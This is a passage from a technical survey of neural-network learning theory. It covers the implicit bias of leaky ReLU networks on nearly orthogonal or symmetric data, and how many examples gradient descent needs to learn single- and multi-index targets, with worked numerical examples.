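Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, found such a property. Their network has $m$ leaky ReLU neurons. They train the first layer and hold the output weights at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the lengths of the shortest and longest training inputs, and $R$ their ratio. The condition is

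$$R_{\min}^2 \ \ge\ 3\gamma^{-3} R^2\, n \max_{i\ne j} |x_i \cdot x_j|.$$

Under this condition the margin problem has exactly one KKT point, which is its global optimum. Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow converges to it from any starting weights.

The reason is that each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs. A neuron's response to example $i$ contains one term proportional to $\|x_i\|^2$ and $n-1$ cross terms, which the condition keeps too small to change the sign. Every neuron with a positive output weight therefore responds positively to all the positive examples and negatively to all the negative ones. These neurons then have the same slopes on every example, which makes their weights identical, and likewise for the neurons with negative output weights. The whole network reduces to

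$$f(x) = \phi(p \cdot x) - \phi(q \cdot x)$$

for two vectors $p$ and $q$. Since the leaky ReLU always increases, $f(x)$ is positive exactly when $p \cdot x > q \cdot x$. The decision boundary is flat, however many neurons the network has.

This linear classifier need not have the largest margin, but its margin is at least $(\kappa+\gamma)/2$ times the largest possible, where $\kappa$ is 1 if the network has equally many neurons of each sign and is smaller otherwise. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the margin is at least three quarters of the largest possible.

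Every training example lies exactly on the margin and every $\lambda_i$ is positive, unlike the case of the six points in the plane, where moving the far point usually changed nothing. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and of equal length and $\kappa = 1$, the learned direction is $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the inputs labelled positive minus the sum of those labelled negative, so all examples count equally.

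The condition does not mention the labels, so a network trained on shuffled labels ends with a flat boundary as well.

A second theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps, for a smoothed leaky ReLU and a small enough random initialisation. It bounds the stable rank of the weight matrix, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_2^2$, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank never exceeds the ordinary rank and, unlike the ordinary rank, changes little under small perturbations. At initialisation it is roughly the smaller of the number of neurons and the number of input coordinates. After one step it is below a constant that depends on neither number, and it stays below that constant for the rest of training.

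Frei and colleagues also measured the stable rank of ReLU networks with 512 neurons and bias terms, trained on CIFAR-10, a setting their theory does not cover. With the default initialisation of the software library TensorFlow, the rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it fell quickly to 3.25, then rose again when the network began to overfit. On these images, the scale of the starting weights therefore seems to determine whether the rank is low. The accuracy curves of the two runs were nearly the same despite the difference in rank.

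The leak in the activation also matters. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) reports experiments on nearly orthogonal data in which the stable rank tended to 1 for leaky networks with large slopes but not for ReLU networks. For wide ReLU networks on exactly orthogonal inputs, it tended to 2. A ReLU neuron that is off for an example receives no gradient from it, so different neurons can keep fitting different subsets of the data.

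### Symmetric data, and three extra points

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied separable datasets that are symmetric, meaning that whenever $x$ is a training input with label $y$, $-x$ is also a training input, with label $-y$. They train both layers of a leaky ReLU network by gradient flow from very small random weights. They prove that the network converges exactly to the maximum-margin linear classifier, and their only further assumptions are some technical conditions.

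While the weights are tiny, the neurons hardly interact, and each one follows gradient ascent on the function $\sum_i y_i\, \phi(w \cdot x_i)$. Because $\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1+\gamma)z$, pairing each input with its mirror image makes this function linear in $w$. All neurons therefore turn towards the line along $\sum_i y_i x_i$. From then on the network behaves like one with two neurons, which slowly rotate to the maximum-margin direction. This requires at least one neuron of each kind. With $m$ neurons, the probability of having both kinds is $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, which is a half for two neurons and 99.8 per cent for ten.

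The six points in the plane form a symmetric dataset. Neurons trained on it would first gather along (6, 5), the sum of the positive points, and then turn by about five degrees to (1, 1). Six points in two dimensions are far from orthogonal, so the theorem of Frei and colleagues does not apply to them.

The proof needs the small starting weights. Lyu and colleagues show a symmetric dataset with other KKT directions whose margin is below the maximum, so one has to follow the path of training to know that it avoids them. Symmetry is also a strange assumption for photographs. Once the average image is subtracted, it would mean labelling something like the photographic negative of a cat as a dog.

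Without symmetry, the conclusion breaks easily. To any separable dataset with maximum-margin direction $w^*$, Lyu and colleagues add three positive points,

$$H w^*, \qquad \epsilon w^* + K w_\perp, \qquad \epsilon w^* - K w_\perp,$$

where $w_\perp$ is a unit vector at right angles to $w^*$. For large enough $H$ and $K$ and small enough $\epsilon$, gradient flow from small weights converges with high probability to a classifier with a flat boundary and a suboptimal margin. The point at $Hw^*$ is so long that it pulls the neurons towards $w^*$ early on. The other two lie very close to the flat boundary, and a bent boundary could keep much further away from them.

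Suppose the original data are a positive point at (0, 1) and a negative one at (0, −1), the two close points are at (10, 0.01) and (−10, 0.01), and $\gamma = 0.5$. The limit in the theorem is the function $\tfrac12\phi(w^*\!\cdot x)$, which has a normalised margin of 0.005. Adding two neurons along the horizontal axis, while keeping the total size of the weights the same, bends the boundary and gives a margin of 0.208, about 40 times as large. The theorem does not specify how large $H$ and $K$ must be, so these points may not be extreme enough for it to apply. Still, on data that a straight line separates, training can converge to a classifier whose margin is far below the maximum.

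### Clusters

Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with the positive class centred at $\mu$ and the negative class at $-\mu$. If $d$ is much larger than $n^2$ and the centres are not too far from the origin, the random part of each example dominates, so the training points are nearly orthogonal even though they form two clusters. Frei and colleagues note that a linear boundary is ideal in this case.

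In the XOR arrangement, the data form four clouds centred at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ at right angles, and points that lie more along $\mu_1$ than along $\mu_2$ have the positive label. The points $x$ and $-x$ have the same label and are equally likely, but a linear classifier through the origin gives them opposite labels, so it is wrong half the time. In two dimensions, with little noise, a network that fits enough of these data must have a nonlinear boundary. In a high enough dimension, the near-orthogonality condition holds again and gradient flow ends with a linear one. The network then fits every training example, partly by memorising noise, but has a test error of 50 per cent.

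The two datasets have the same arrangement of clusters and differ only in the dimension of the noise relative to the number of examples. This difference changes the learned solution from a useful classifier to one that does no better than chance. These results describe the limit of long training, however. Frei and colleagues cite work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett showing that ReLU networks can generalise well on noisy high-dimensional XOR data if training stops early.

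With more directions in the data, the weights can have a higher rank. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a convolutional network on images made of patches. In each class, the informative patches come from a set of $K$ orthonormal vectors, and the stable rank of the trained filters approaches $2K$, the rank of the data without noise. The proof needs $d$ to be at least of order $n^4$, which is much stricter than $n^2$.

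### Fitting numbers instead of classes

In regression the labels are real numbers and the loss is the squared error. The weights then converge to a finite point, and the counterpart of the margin problem is to find the smallest weights that fit the data, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero finds this solution for linear regression, but may not for a single ReLU neuron. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, recount a counterexample by Vardi and Shamir in which three points in three dimensions rule out a general characterisation of this kind. Boursier and coauthors had shown that training does reach the minimum-norm solution when the inputs are exactly orthogonal, under a condition on the starting weights that in practice requires an enormous width.

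Lai and colleagues work between these cases, with random inputs in high dimension. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance, and let every label have a size between $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$. They define two effective dimensions and require

$$d_2 = \frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2} \ge C_0^2\, n^2\, \frac{y_{\max}^2}{y_{\min}^2}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\lambda_1} \ge C_0\, n^{1.5}\, \frac{y_{\max}}{y_{\min}},$$

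for a large unspecified constant $C_0$. The labels can otherwise be arbitrary. The starting weights must be small and must make the neuron respond positively to every training example.

They prove that after one step the neuron is off for all examples with negative labels and on for all the others, and stays that way. The rest of training is then linear regression on the positive examples alone. With two neurons of opposite sign, one fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative ones. The assumption about the starting weights is strong. In their simulations with an ordinary random start, when the neuron was initially off for a positive example, it stayed off for that example, and gradient descent reached only a local minimum.

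When positive and negative labels are both common, the distance from the learned weights to the minimum-norm solution is of order $\sqrt{n/\sum_k\lambda_k}$. This distance and the length of the minimum-norm solution shrink at the same rate as the dimension grows, so the two solutions do not get closer in relative terms. Lai and colleagues describe them as very close because the absolute distance shrinks.

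When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the gap between the learned solution and the minimum-norm solution comes from the finite step size, and the geometry of the data plays no part in it. Suppose the inputs all have squared length $s$, the step size is $1/(2s)$, and the labels are $\pm1$. A negative example starts with a tiny positive response, and the first step pushes it to about −0.5. The neuron is then off for this example, so the response stays there, whereas the minimum-norm solution has a response of 0. With equally many positive and negative examples, the distance between the two solutions is half the length of the minimum-norm one, in any dimension. Smaller steps would shrink the gap, but the theorem sets a lower limit on the step size.

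Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, assume exactly orthonormal inputs and ask what happens at realistic widths. They use gradient flow on both layers, and take the limit of ever smaller starting weights. Each neuron is initially on for a random half or so of the examples and can only ever fit those, and only the ones whose label has the same sign as its output weight. While a neuron is tiny it grows exponentially, at the rate

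$$\frac1n\sqrt{\textstyle\sum y_i^2},$$

where the sum runs over the examples it can fit that no other neuron has fitted yet. The loss stays flat until one neuron reaches a visible size. It then quickly fits all of its examples, the loss drops, the remaining neurons lose those examples from their sums, and the wait begins again. A short algorithm computes the whole sequence from the data and the starting weights without any training. In a run with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted.

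The number of neurons needs to be only of order $\log n$ for the network to fit all the data. The proof bounds the main probability of failure by $n(3/4)^m$, which for 50,000 examples falls to one per cent at 54 neurons. At such widths the network almost never reaches the minimum-norm solution, as Boursier and others had already shown. Town and colleagues prove that it comes close, with

$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \le 5\,(\sqrt{n_+} + \sqrt{n_-})\max_i|y_i|,$$

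where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the positive and negative labels. If all labels are $\pm1$, the minimum is the same expression without the 5. The formula for groups of orthonormal examples gives a feeling for the constant. Each new neuron fits about half of what remains, so the groups have sizes $n_+/2$, $n_+/4$ and so on, and the square roots add up to about $2.4\sqrt{n_+}$.

Under this data assumption, training need not reach the best stationary point, or the same one every time. The groups that form depend on the random initialisation, and the theorem only bounds how inefficient the grouping can be. Town and colleagues leave extensions to weakly interacting inputs and to clusters with orthogonal centres for future work.

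### How many points can be nearly orthogonal

Ignoring constants, the near-orthogonality condition requires each squared length to exceed $n$ times the largest inner product between two different inputs. For independent standard Gaussian coordinates in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, squared lengths are close to 10,000 and a typical inner product has size $\sqrt d = 100$. Ten points form 45 pairs, and the largest inner product among them is usually about 240. Ten times this is 2,400, well below 10,000, so the condition holds. A hundred points form 4,950 pairs, with a largest inner product of about 380. A hundred times this is 38,000, so the condition fails. It starts to fail at around 30 points.

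The constants in the theorems make the condition much harder to satisfy. The next table gives the dimension at which standard Gaussian inputs satisfy it about half the time, treating all inputs as equally long. For the theorem on gradient descent, Frei and colleagues replace $3\gamma^{-3}R^2$ with $5\gamma^{-2}C_R$, where $C_R = 10R^2\gamma^{-2} + 10$.

| Condition | Factor in front of $n$ | Dimension for 10 points | Dimension for 100 points |
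|---|---|---|---|
| No constant | 1 | 590 | 145,000 |
| Gradient flow, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 24 | 340,000 | 84 million |
| Gradient flow, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 3,000 | 5 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Gradient descent, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1,000 | 590 million | 145 billion |

The ten points in 10,000 dimensions therefore do not meet the assumptions of the actual theorem unless the slope is close to 1, where the network is nearly linear. Nobody claims that these constants are the best possible, and the conclusion may well hold far beyond them. But the proof does not cover those cases, so the evidence there is experimental.

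Even with better constants, the condition cannot hold when there are more training points than input coordinates. If each diagonal entry in the matrix of inner products $x_i \cdot x_j$ exceeds $n$ times the absolute value of every off-diagonal entry, it also exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other $n-1$ entries in its row. A matrix with this property is invertible, so the inputs are linearly independent, and there can be at most $d$ of them. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates each, the limit is 3,072 images. The full training set has 50,000, and even two of its ten classes contain 10,000.

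Taking a small subset does not help much. Pure Gaussian noise with 3,072 coordinates satisfies the condition without constants only up to 18 or 19 points, and images resemble each other far more than noise samples do. For inputs of equal length, the condition requires every cosine similarity to be below $1/n$, so a single pair of photographs with a similarity of 0.5 violates it for every $n$.

The effective dimensions that Lai and colleagues use do not depend on the worst pair, and they allow the variance to differ between directions. Their assumption still requires $n^2$ to be smaller than $d_2$. If the $k$-th eigenvalue of 3,072-dimensional data were proportional to $1/k$, $d_2$ would be 45 and $d_\infty$ would be 8.6, so the assumption would permit at most four examples even with $C_0$ set to 1.

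Other relaxations have different drawbacks. According to Lai and colleagues, Dana and coauthors prove that wide enough networks fit high-dimensional data, but do not say which solution the networks reach. Phuong and Lampert assume orthogonally separable data, in which inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have zero or negative ones. This allows tight clusters and puts no limit on $n$, and Lyu and colleagues report that every KKT direction then has the largest possible margin. But the assumption has to hold for every pair of examples, and 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs. Raw photographs don't satisfy it, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are their inner products.

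Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson make an assumption about the training run instead of the data. They assume that from some time on, neurons whose output weights have the same sign classify each training example the same way. For a leaky ReLU network trained on separable data, this again gives a linear classifier. Frei and colleagues remark that it is unclear beforehand when the assumption will hold, but it is easy to test in a trained network.

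The theorem for nearly orthogonal data does not apply if the smallest squared length of the training inputs, divided by the largest inner product between two different ones, is below $n$. A reader can still test for the predicted solution by training a two-layer leaky ReLU network without bias terms from small weights, and continuing well past the point where it fits every example. The outputs $y_i f(x_i)$ should become nearly equal across the training set, and the stable rank should fall to 2 or less. The sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, should give a linear classifier that classifies new inputs exactly as the network does. If the outputs stay spread out, or the linear classifier and the network keep disagreeing on new inputs, the geometry of the data has not led to the two-neuron form.

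## Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on a few directions

Near-orthogonality fails as soon as a training set has more examples than coordinates. Another family of theorems avoids this limit on the number of examples by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels depend on them through only a few unknown directions. These theorems state how many examples gradient descent needs to find those directions.

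In a single-index model, the label is $y = f(u \cdot x)$, where $u$ is a hidden unit vector with $d$ coordinates and the link function $f$ takes a single number. A multi-index model has $r$ hidden directions, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and the label is $y = g(u_1 \cdot x, \dots, u_r \cdot x)$. The convolutional target of Brutzkus and Globerson is a multi-index model with one direction for each patch.

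### How fast the overlap grows

Hermite polynomials are to Gaussian inputs roughly what sine waves are to periodic signals. After the constant $h_0 = 1$, the first three are

$$h_1(z) = z, \qquad h_2(z) = \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_3(z) = \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt 6}.$$

For a standard Gaussian $Z$, the average of $h_j(Z)\,h_k(Z)$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Any link function $f$ with finite variance is a sum $\sum_k c_k h_k(z)$ with coefficients $c_k = \mathbb{E}[f(Z)\,h_k(Z)]$. The information exponent is the smallest $k \ge 1$ for which $c_k$ is not zero. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists this exponent as 1 for $z$ and the ReLU, 2 for $|z|$ and $z^2$, and $k$ for $h_k$.

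Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that this number determines how long training takes. Consider one neuron $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ whose weight vector $w$ always has length one, and let $m = w \cdot u$ be its overlap with the hidden direction. If the inputs are isotropic (equal variance in every direction), $w \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ are Gaussian with correlation $m$, and

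$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_j(w\cdot x)\,h_k(u\cdot x)\big] = \begin{cases} m^k & \text{if } j = k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Writing $a_k$ for the Hermite coefficients of $\sigma$, the average squared loss is

$$\sum_k a_k^2 + \sum_k c_k^2 - 2\sum_k a_k c_k\, m^k.$$

Only the last sum depends on $w$. If its first nonzero term after the constant has order $k$, the slope near $m = 0$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. A random start in $d$ dimensions has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the slope there is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$.

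Each step of size $\eta$ then raises the overlap by about $\eta\, m^{k-1}$, leaving out constants. For $k \ge 3$, growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to a sizeable overlap takes about $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$ steps. A large $\eta$ would make this quick, but there is also noise. In one-pass gradient descent, every step uses one new example and never returns to it, and each example adds a random error of about $\eta$ to the overlap. After $T$ steps these errors have added up, as in a random walk, to about $\eta\sqrt T$. To keep this below the starting overlap, $\eta$ can be at most about $1/\sqrt{dT}$. Inserting this value gives $T = d^{(k-2)/2}\sqrt{dT}$, and hence

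$$T \approx d^{\,k-1}.$$

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that training needs on the order of $d$ examples for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for $k \ge 3$, and that these counts are sharp up to logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is sizeable, order $d$ further examples are enough to finish training, whatever the exponent. In 3,000 dimensions, they trained on 300,000 examples with the link $z^2$ and on 90 million with $z^3-3z$. In both cases, moving the overlap away from zero took almost all the examples. Runs of 1.5 million examples were enough for both links when the overlap started at 0.5.

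The proof keeps $w$ at length one and uses small steps. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) remove both restrictions from the lower bound. They show that standard one-pass training on Gaussian inputs needs at least about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ examples, including for multi-index targets. For deep networks, they must also assume that rare, unusually large gradients do not dominate training. They use the correlation loss, which falls as the product of output and label rises.

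The theorem also assumes that the average loss keeps falling from $m=0$ to $m=1$. Ben Arous and colleagues note that nobody can verify this empirically, because it concerns the unknown data distribution. The assumption can fail when the neuron's activation differs from the link function. In one of their examples, the loss is $m^4 - m^2$ plus a constant, and training settles at $m = 1/\sqrt2$, which is 45 degrees from the hidden direction. The assumption also fails for a ReLU neuron without a bias term when the target is $h_3$. The ReLU is half of $z$ plus half of $|z|$, so its third-order coefficient is zero and its average loss on this target is the same in every direction.

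### A third-order target in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose $d = 1{,}000$ and the target and the neuron both use $h_3$. The starting overlap is about 0.03, and training needs on the order of $d^2$, or a million, examples. A linear target would need on the order of a thousand.

Now let a linear term account for a share $s$ of the target's variance, so that $f = \sqrt{1-s}\,h_3 + \sqrt s\,h_1$, and give the neuron the same activation. The slope is proportional to

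$$s + 3(1-s)\,m^2.$$

At the start the second term is about 0.003, so a linear share above 0.3 per cent dominates. If the pure third-order target takes a million examples, solving the growth equation up to an overlap of one half gives about 320,000 examples for a linear share of 1 per cent and about 44,000 for a share of 10 per cent, assuming that the noise per step does not change. A share of 0.01 per cent reduces the count by only about 2 per cent.

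All three mixtures have information exponent 1. The exponent describes what happens as $d$ grows with the link function fixed, but at a given dimension the sizes of the coefficients matter just as much. Barzilai and Shamir treat an extreme case, $\sin(u \cdot x)$ with $u$ of length $\sqrt d$, which is closely related to Shamir's cosine wave. Its exponent is also 1, but its linear coefficient is $\sqrt d\, e^{-d/2}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-216}$ in 1,000 dimensions. They prove that the loss of a two-layer network hardly changes for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. This number grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, but it is only about 22,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

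### The average Hessian

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, found a condition under which a two-layer ReLU network learns a polynomial of any degree $p$ in $r$ hidden directions. It concerns the Hessian, the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over isotropic Gaussian inputs:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big].$$

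The target $f^*$ is constant along every direction orthogonal to the hidden subspace, so $H$ has rank at most $r$. The condition is that the rank is exactly $r$. With one hidden direction, this means $c_2 \neq 0$.

Their training procedure is unusual. It first subtracts the mean and a linear fit from the labels, then takes one large gradient step on the first layer, with a weight penalty set so that the starting weights cancel. After that it trains only the output layer. The gradient for a neuron with starting weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$ is

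$$-\frac{2a_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,H w_j \;+\; \text{terms of order } \sqrt r/d,$$

so after the step each neuron points approximately along $Hw_j$, which lies in the hidden subspace. The main term has length of about $1/\sqrt d$, and the sampling noise in a gradient averaged over $n$ examples has length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The noise is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. The output layer then has to fit a polynomial in only $r$ variables. The total comes to

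$$n \approx d^2 r + d\, r^p,$$

whereas kernel methods need about $d^p$. Damian and colleagues also give a lower bound of about $d^{p/2}$ for some polynomials that depend on one direction and violate the condition.

For $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 3$ and $p = 6$, the upper bound is about 3.7 million examples and the kernel count is $10^{18}$. Without the condition, the lower bound is $10^9$. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and a number $\kappa$ that measures how close $H$ is to having lower rank. The second term of the upper bound includes a factor $\kappa^{2p}$, so $\kappa = 2$ raises that term from 729,000 to about 3 billion, which is more than the lower bound for targets that fail the condition. The lower bound is also partly heuristic, because its proof allows adversarial errors in the averages that the algorithm receives, whereas sampling errors are random.

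In a ten-dimensional experiment, the target was an equal mixture of a second-order and a fourth-order Hermite polynomial in one direction. The procedure learned both parts with 100 neurons, while two kernel methods learned only the second-order part. Damian and colleagues then used the second-order signal to help with a harder target, a pure third-order polynomial in the same direction. After training on at least about $d^2$ examples of a mixed target, the network could start to fit the harder one when only its output layer was retrained, using a number of examples that did not depend on $d$.

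When the condition fails, the network can miss a direction that the target depends on. The target $h_2(u_1 \cdot x) + h_3(u_2 \cdot x)$ depends on two directions, but its average Hessian has rank one. If there are only enough examples to isolate the main term of the gradient, every neuron ends up near the line along $u_1$, and no choice of output weights can then represent the dependence on $u_2$.

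### Unequal variances

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, let Gaussian inputs have a general covariance $\Sigma$ and train one ReLU neuron by plain one-pass gradient descent on the correlation loss. They prove that it still reaches a sizeable overlap with the hidden direction. The cost depends on an effective dimension,

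$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{u^\top \Sigma\, u},$$

the total variance divided by the variance along $u$. If $u$ is one of the principal directions and $k \ge 3$, their count is roughly $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,k-1}$.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 principal directions have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.01, and the link function has exponent 4. If $u$ is one of the 100, the effective dimension is 109 and the count is about 1.3 million, compared with a billion for isotropic inputs. If $u$ is one of the other 900, the same formula gives about $10^{12}$, but the theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the variance along $u$ is not small compared with the largest variance. Unequal variances can probably make the direction either much easier or much harder to find.

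Anisotropic inputs can also stop training from finding $u$ at all. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a covariance with a spike, a single direction whose variance is $1+\kappa$ times that of the others (this $\kappa$ is unrelated to the Hessian's). Even when the spike lies exactly along $u$, a ReLU neuron with unit-length weights trained by gradient flow on infinite data never exceeds an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $u$ if the information exponent $k$ is above 2 and $\kappa$ is moderate (up to roughly 100 for $k=4$ and $d=1{,}000$). This happens because the squared loss contains the term $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)^2]$, which is constant for isotropic inputs but grows with the spike as $w$ turns towards $u$, so it pushes $w$ away.

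Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes this push. If the spike is large enough and well aligned with $u$, the count is then about $d^3$ for every exponent. Rescaling the gradient by the inverse covariance as well brings the count close to $d$.

The two papers appear to contradict each other. Braun and colleagues attribute their success to leaving the length of the weights free, but they also changed the loss. Their correlation loss, $1 - y\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$, lacks the squared term that causes the trap, so their theorem does not show what plain gradient descent on squared error would do with a spiked covariance.

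### Other input distributions

The formula for the loss in powers of $m$ relies on Gaussian inputs. For other distributions, the loss depends on the direction of $u$ as well as the overlap. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) proves that one-pass training can still recover $u$ for some non-Gaussian inputs if the link function is known. Barzilai and Shamir's general lower bound also covers inputs from a cube or a sphere, but applying it requires working out how flat the loss is for that distribution.

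The third-order target shows how sensitive the exponent is. Let the coordinates of $x$ be independent with mean zero, variance one and a symmetric distribution, and let $q = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4] - 3$ be their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_i\,(z^3 - 3z)\big] = q\,u_i^3, \qquad z = u \cdot x.$$

The target has a linear signal unless $q$ is zero. The signal is tiny when $u$ is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, and the Gaussian theory is then a good approximation, but the signal is strong when $u$ lies along one coordinate.

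This linear signal also points in the wrong direction. For $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, it points along $(0.512, 0.216)$, 14 degrees away from $u$. A linear model trained on these data converges to the wrong direction. A neuron with the correct activation still has its lowest loss at $u$, although the signal can pull it away from $u$ early in training.

### Boolean inputs and staircases

If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $z^3 = z$ for a target along one coordinate, and $z^3-3z$ becomes $-2z$. The third-order target has turned into a linear one. For such inputs, products of different coordinates take over the role of the Hermite polynomials. Consider

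$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

The first function is a staircase function, because each term adds one new coordinate to those before it. Gradient descent can find $x_1$ from the linear term. Once the network's output depends on $x_1$, the product $x_1x_2$ gives a first-order signal for $x_2$, and the last term then does the same for $x_3$. The second function gives no signal until the weights on all three coordinates have grown together.

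Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz made this precise with the merged-staircase property. Damian and colleagues report in the 2022 paper that, in a certain limit of very wide networks, this property is necessary and sufficient for learning with a number of examples linear in $d$. They add that the result depends on the hidden weights starting at zero. The function $x_1x_2$ lacks the property, yet two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of it with linearly many examples.

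The leap of a function is the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, and $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has leap 3. The slope argument suggests that the leap replaces the information exponent in the formula for the number of examples needed in one-pass training. In 1,000 dimensions, learning the three functions would take on the order of 1,000, 7,000 and a million examples, respectively.

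For targets that depend on several directions, the leap is more informative than the exponent, which only concerns the first direction that training finds. For example, $x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$ has exponent 1 but leap 3. A network trained on 50,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions would probably learn only $x_1$, so having too few examples affects both what the network learns and how long training takes.

### Using examples more than once

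The third-order target requires a million examples because of the training method, and a method that selects examples by their labels needs far fewer. The function $z^3-3z$ exceeds 2 only when $z > 2$ and is below $-2$ only when $z < -2$. A statistician can therefore keep only the examples with labels above 2 or below $-2$, flip the sign of the inputs with negative labels, and average the resulting inputs. Out of 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, about 455 remain, and their average has an overlap of about 0.85 with $u$.

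The trick replaces the label $y$ with a function of $y$ that has a linear signal. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent $k$ as the smallest information exponent that any such transformation can achieve. Equivalently, $k$ is the smallest $j$ for which the average of $h_j(u \cdot x)$ among examples with the same label depends on that label. They give an efficient algorithm that needs about $d^{\max(1,k/2)}$ examples and prove matching lower bounds for two broad classes of algorithms. With unlimited computing time, order $d$ examples are always enough.

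| Link function | Information exponent | One-pass count, $d = 1{,}000$ | Generative exponent | Count for the efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 7,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| $h_3(z)$ | 3 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| $h_4(z)$ | 4 | 1 billion | 2 | 1,000 |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 1 billion | 4 | 1 million |

The counts again omit constants. No polynomial has a generative exponent above 2, so the hard cases are fairly unusual non-polynomial functions, such as the one in the last row.

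Gradient descent can transform labels by itself if it sees an example twice. The first step on $(x, y)$ adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to the weights. At the second step, the neuron's input $w \cdot x$ therefore contains a term proportional to $y\|x\|^2$, and the gradient becomes a nonlinear function of $y$. For this reason, Braun and colleagues say that the generative exponent is the relevant one when training can reuse samples, and Barzilai and Shamir exclude reuse from their lower bound. Reuse doesn't change the hidden direction, only how hard it is to find. For an image classifier that makes hundreds of passes through its training set, the one-pass counts are probably far too high.

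Researchers are still working out how much of this ordinary networks can achieve. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) studies whether two-layer networks can match the best efficient algorithms. One data assumption in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* is that the labels have already been transformed so that the two exponents coincide.

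A favourable exponent does not guarantee an easy problem either. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can open a large gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can learn from them, even when the generative exponent is low. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that when the learner's choices influence which data arrive next, the information exponent no longer predicts how well gradient descent performs.

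### Estimating the hidden directions

On real data nobody knows $f$, $u$ or even $r$, so a reader has to estimate the directions before checking anything about them. Low orders are the easiest place to start. After whitening the inputs, one can compare the class means, which carry the first-order signal, and then the class covariances, which carry the second-order signal. If the means differ clearly, training has a linear signal to start from, so a high information exponent is not the obstacle, though a large leap later might be.

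A weak linear signal is easier to detect than to use. Suppose $d = 1{,}000$, the labels have variance one, and the linear coefficient is 0.055, just large enough to matter for the third-order target. With 50,000 Gaussian examples, the squared length of the average of $y\,x$ is about 0.023, of which 0.020 is noise. The remaining 0.003 is more than three times the random fluctuation, so the signal is detectable, but the averaged vector's overlap with $u$ is only about 0.36.

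If the first two orders show nothing, Damian and colleagues provide an estimator for higher orders in the 2024 paper. For order four, one averages the matrix

$$y\,\big[(\|x\|^2 - d - 4)\,xx^\top - (\|x\|^2 - d - 2)\,I\big]$$

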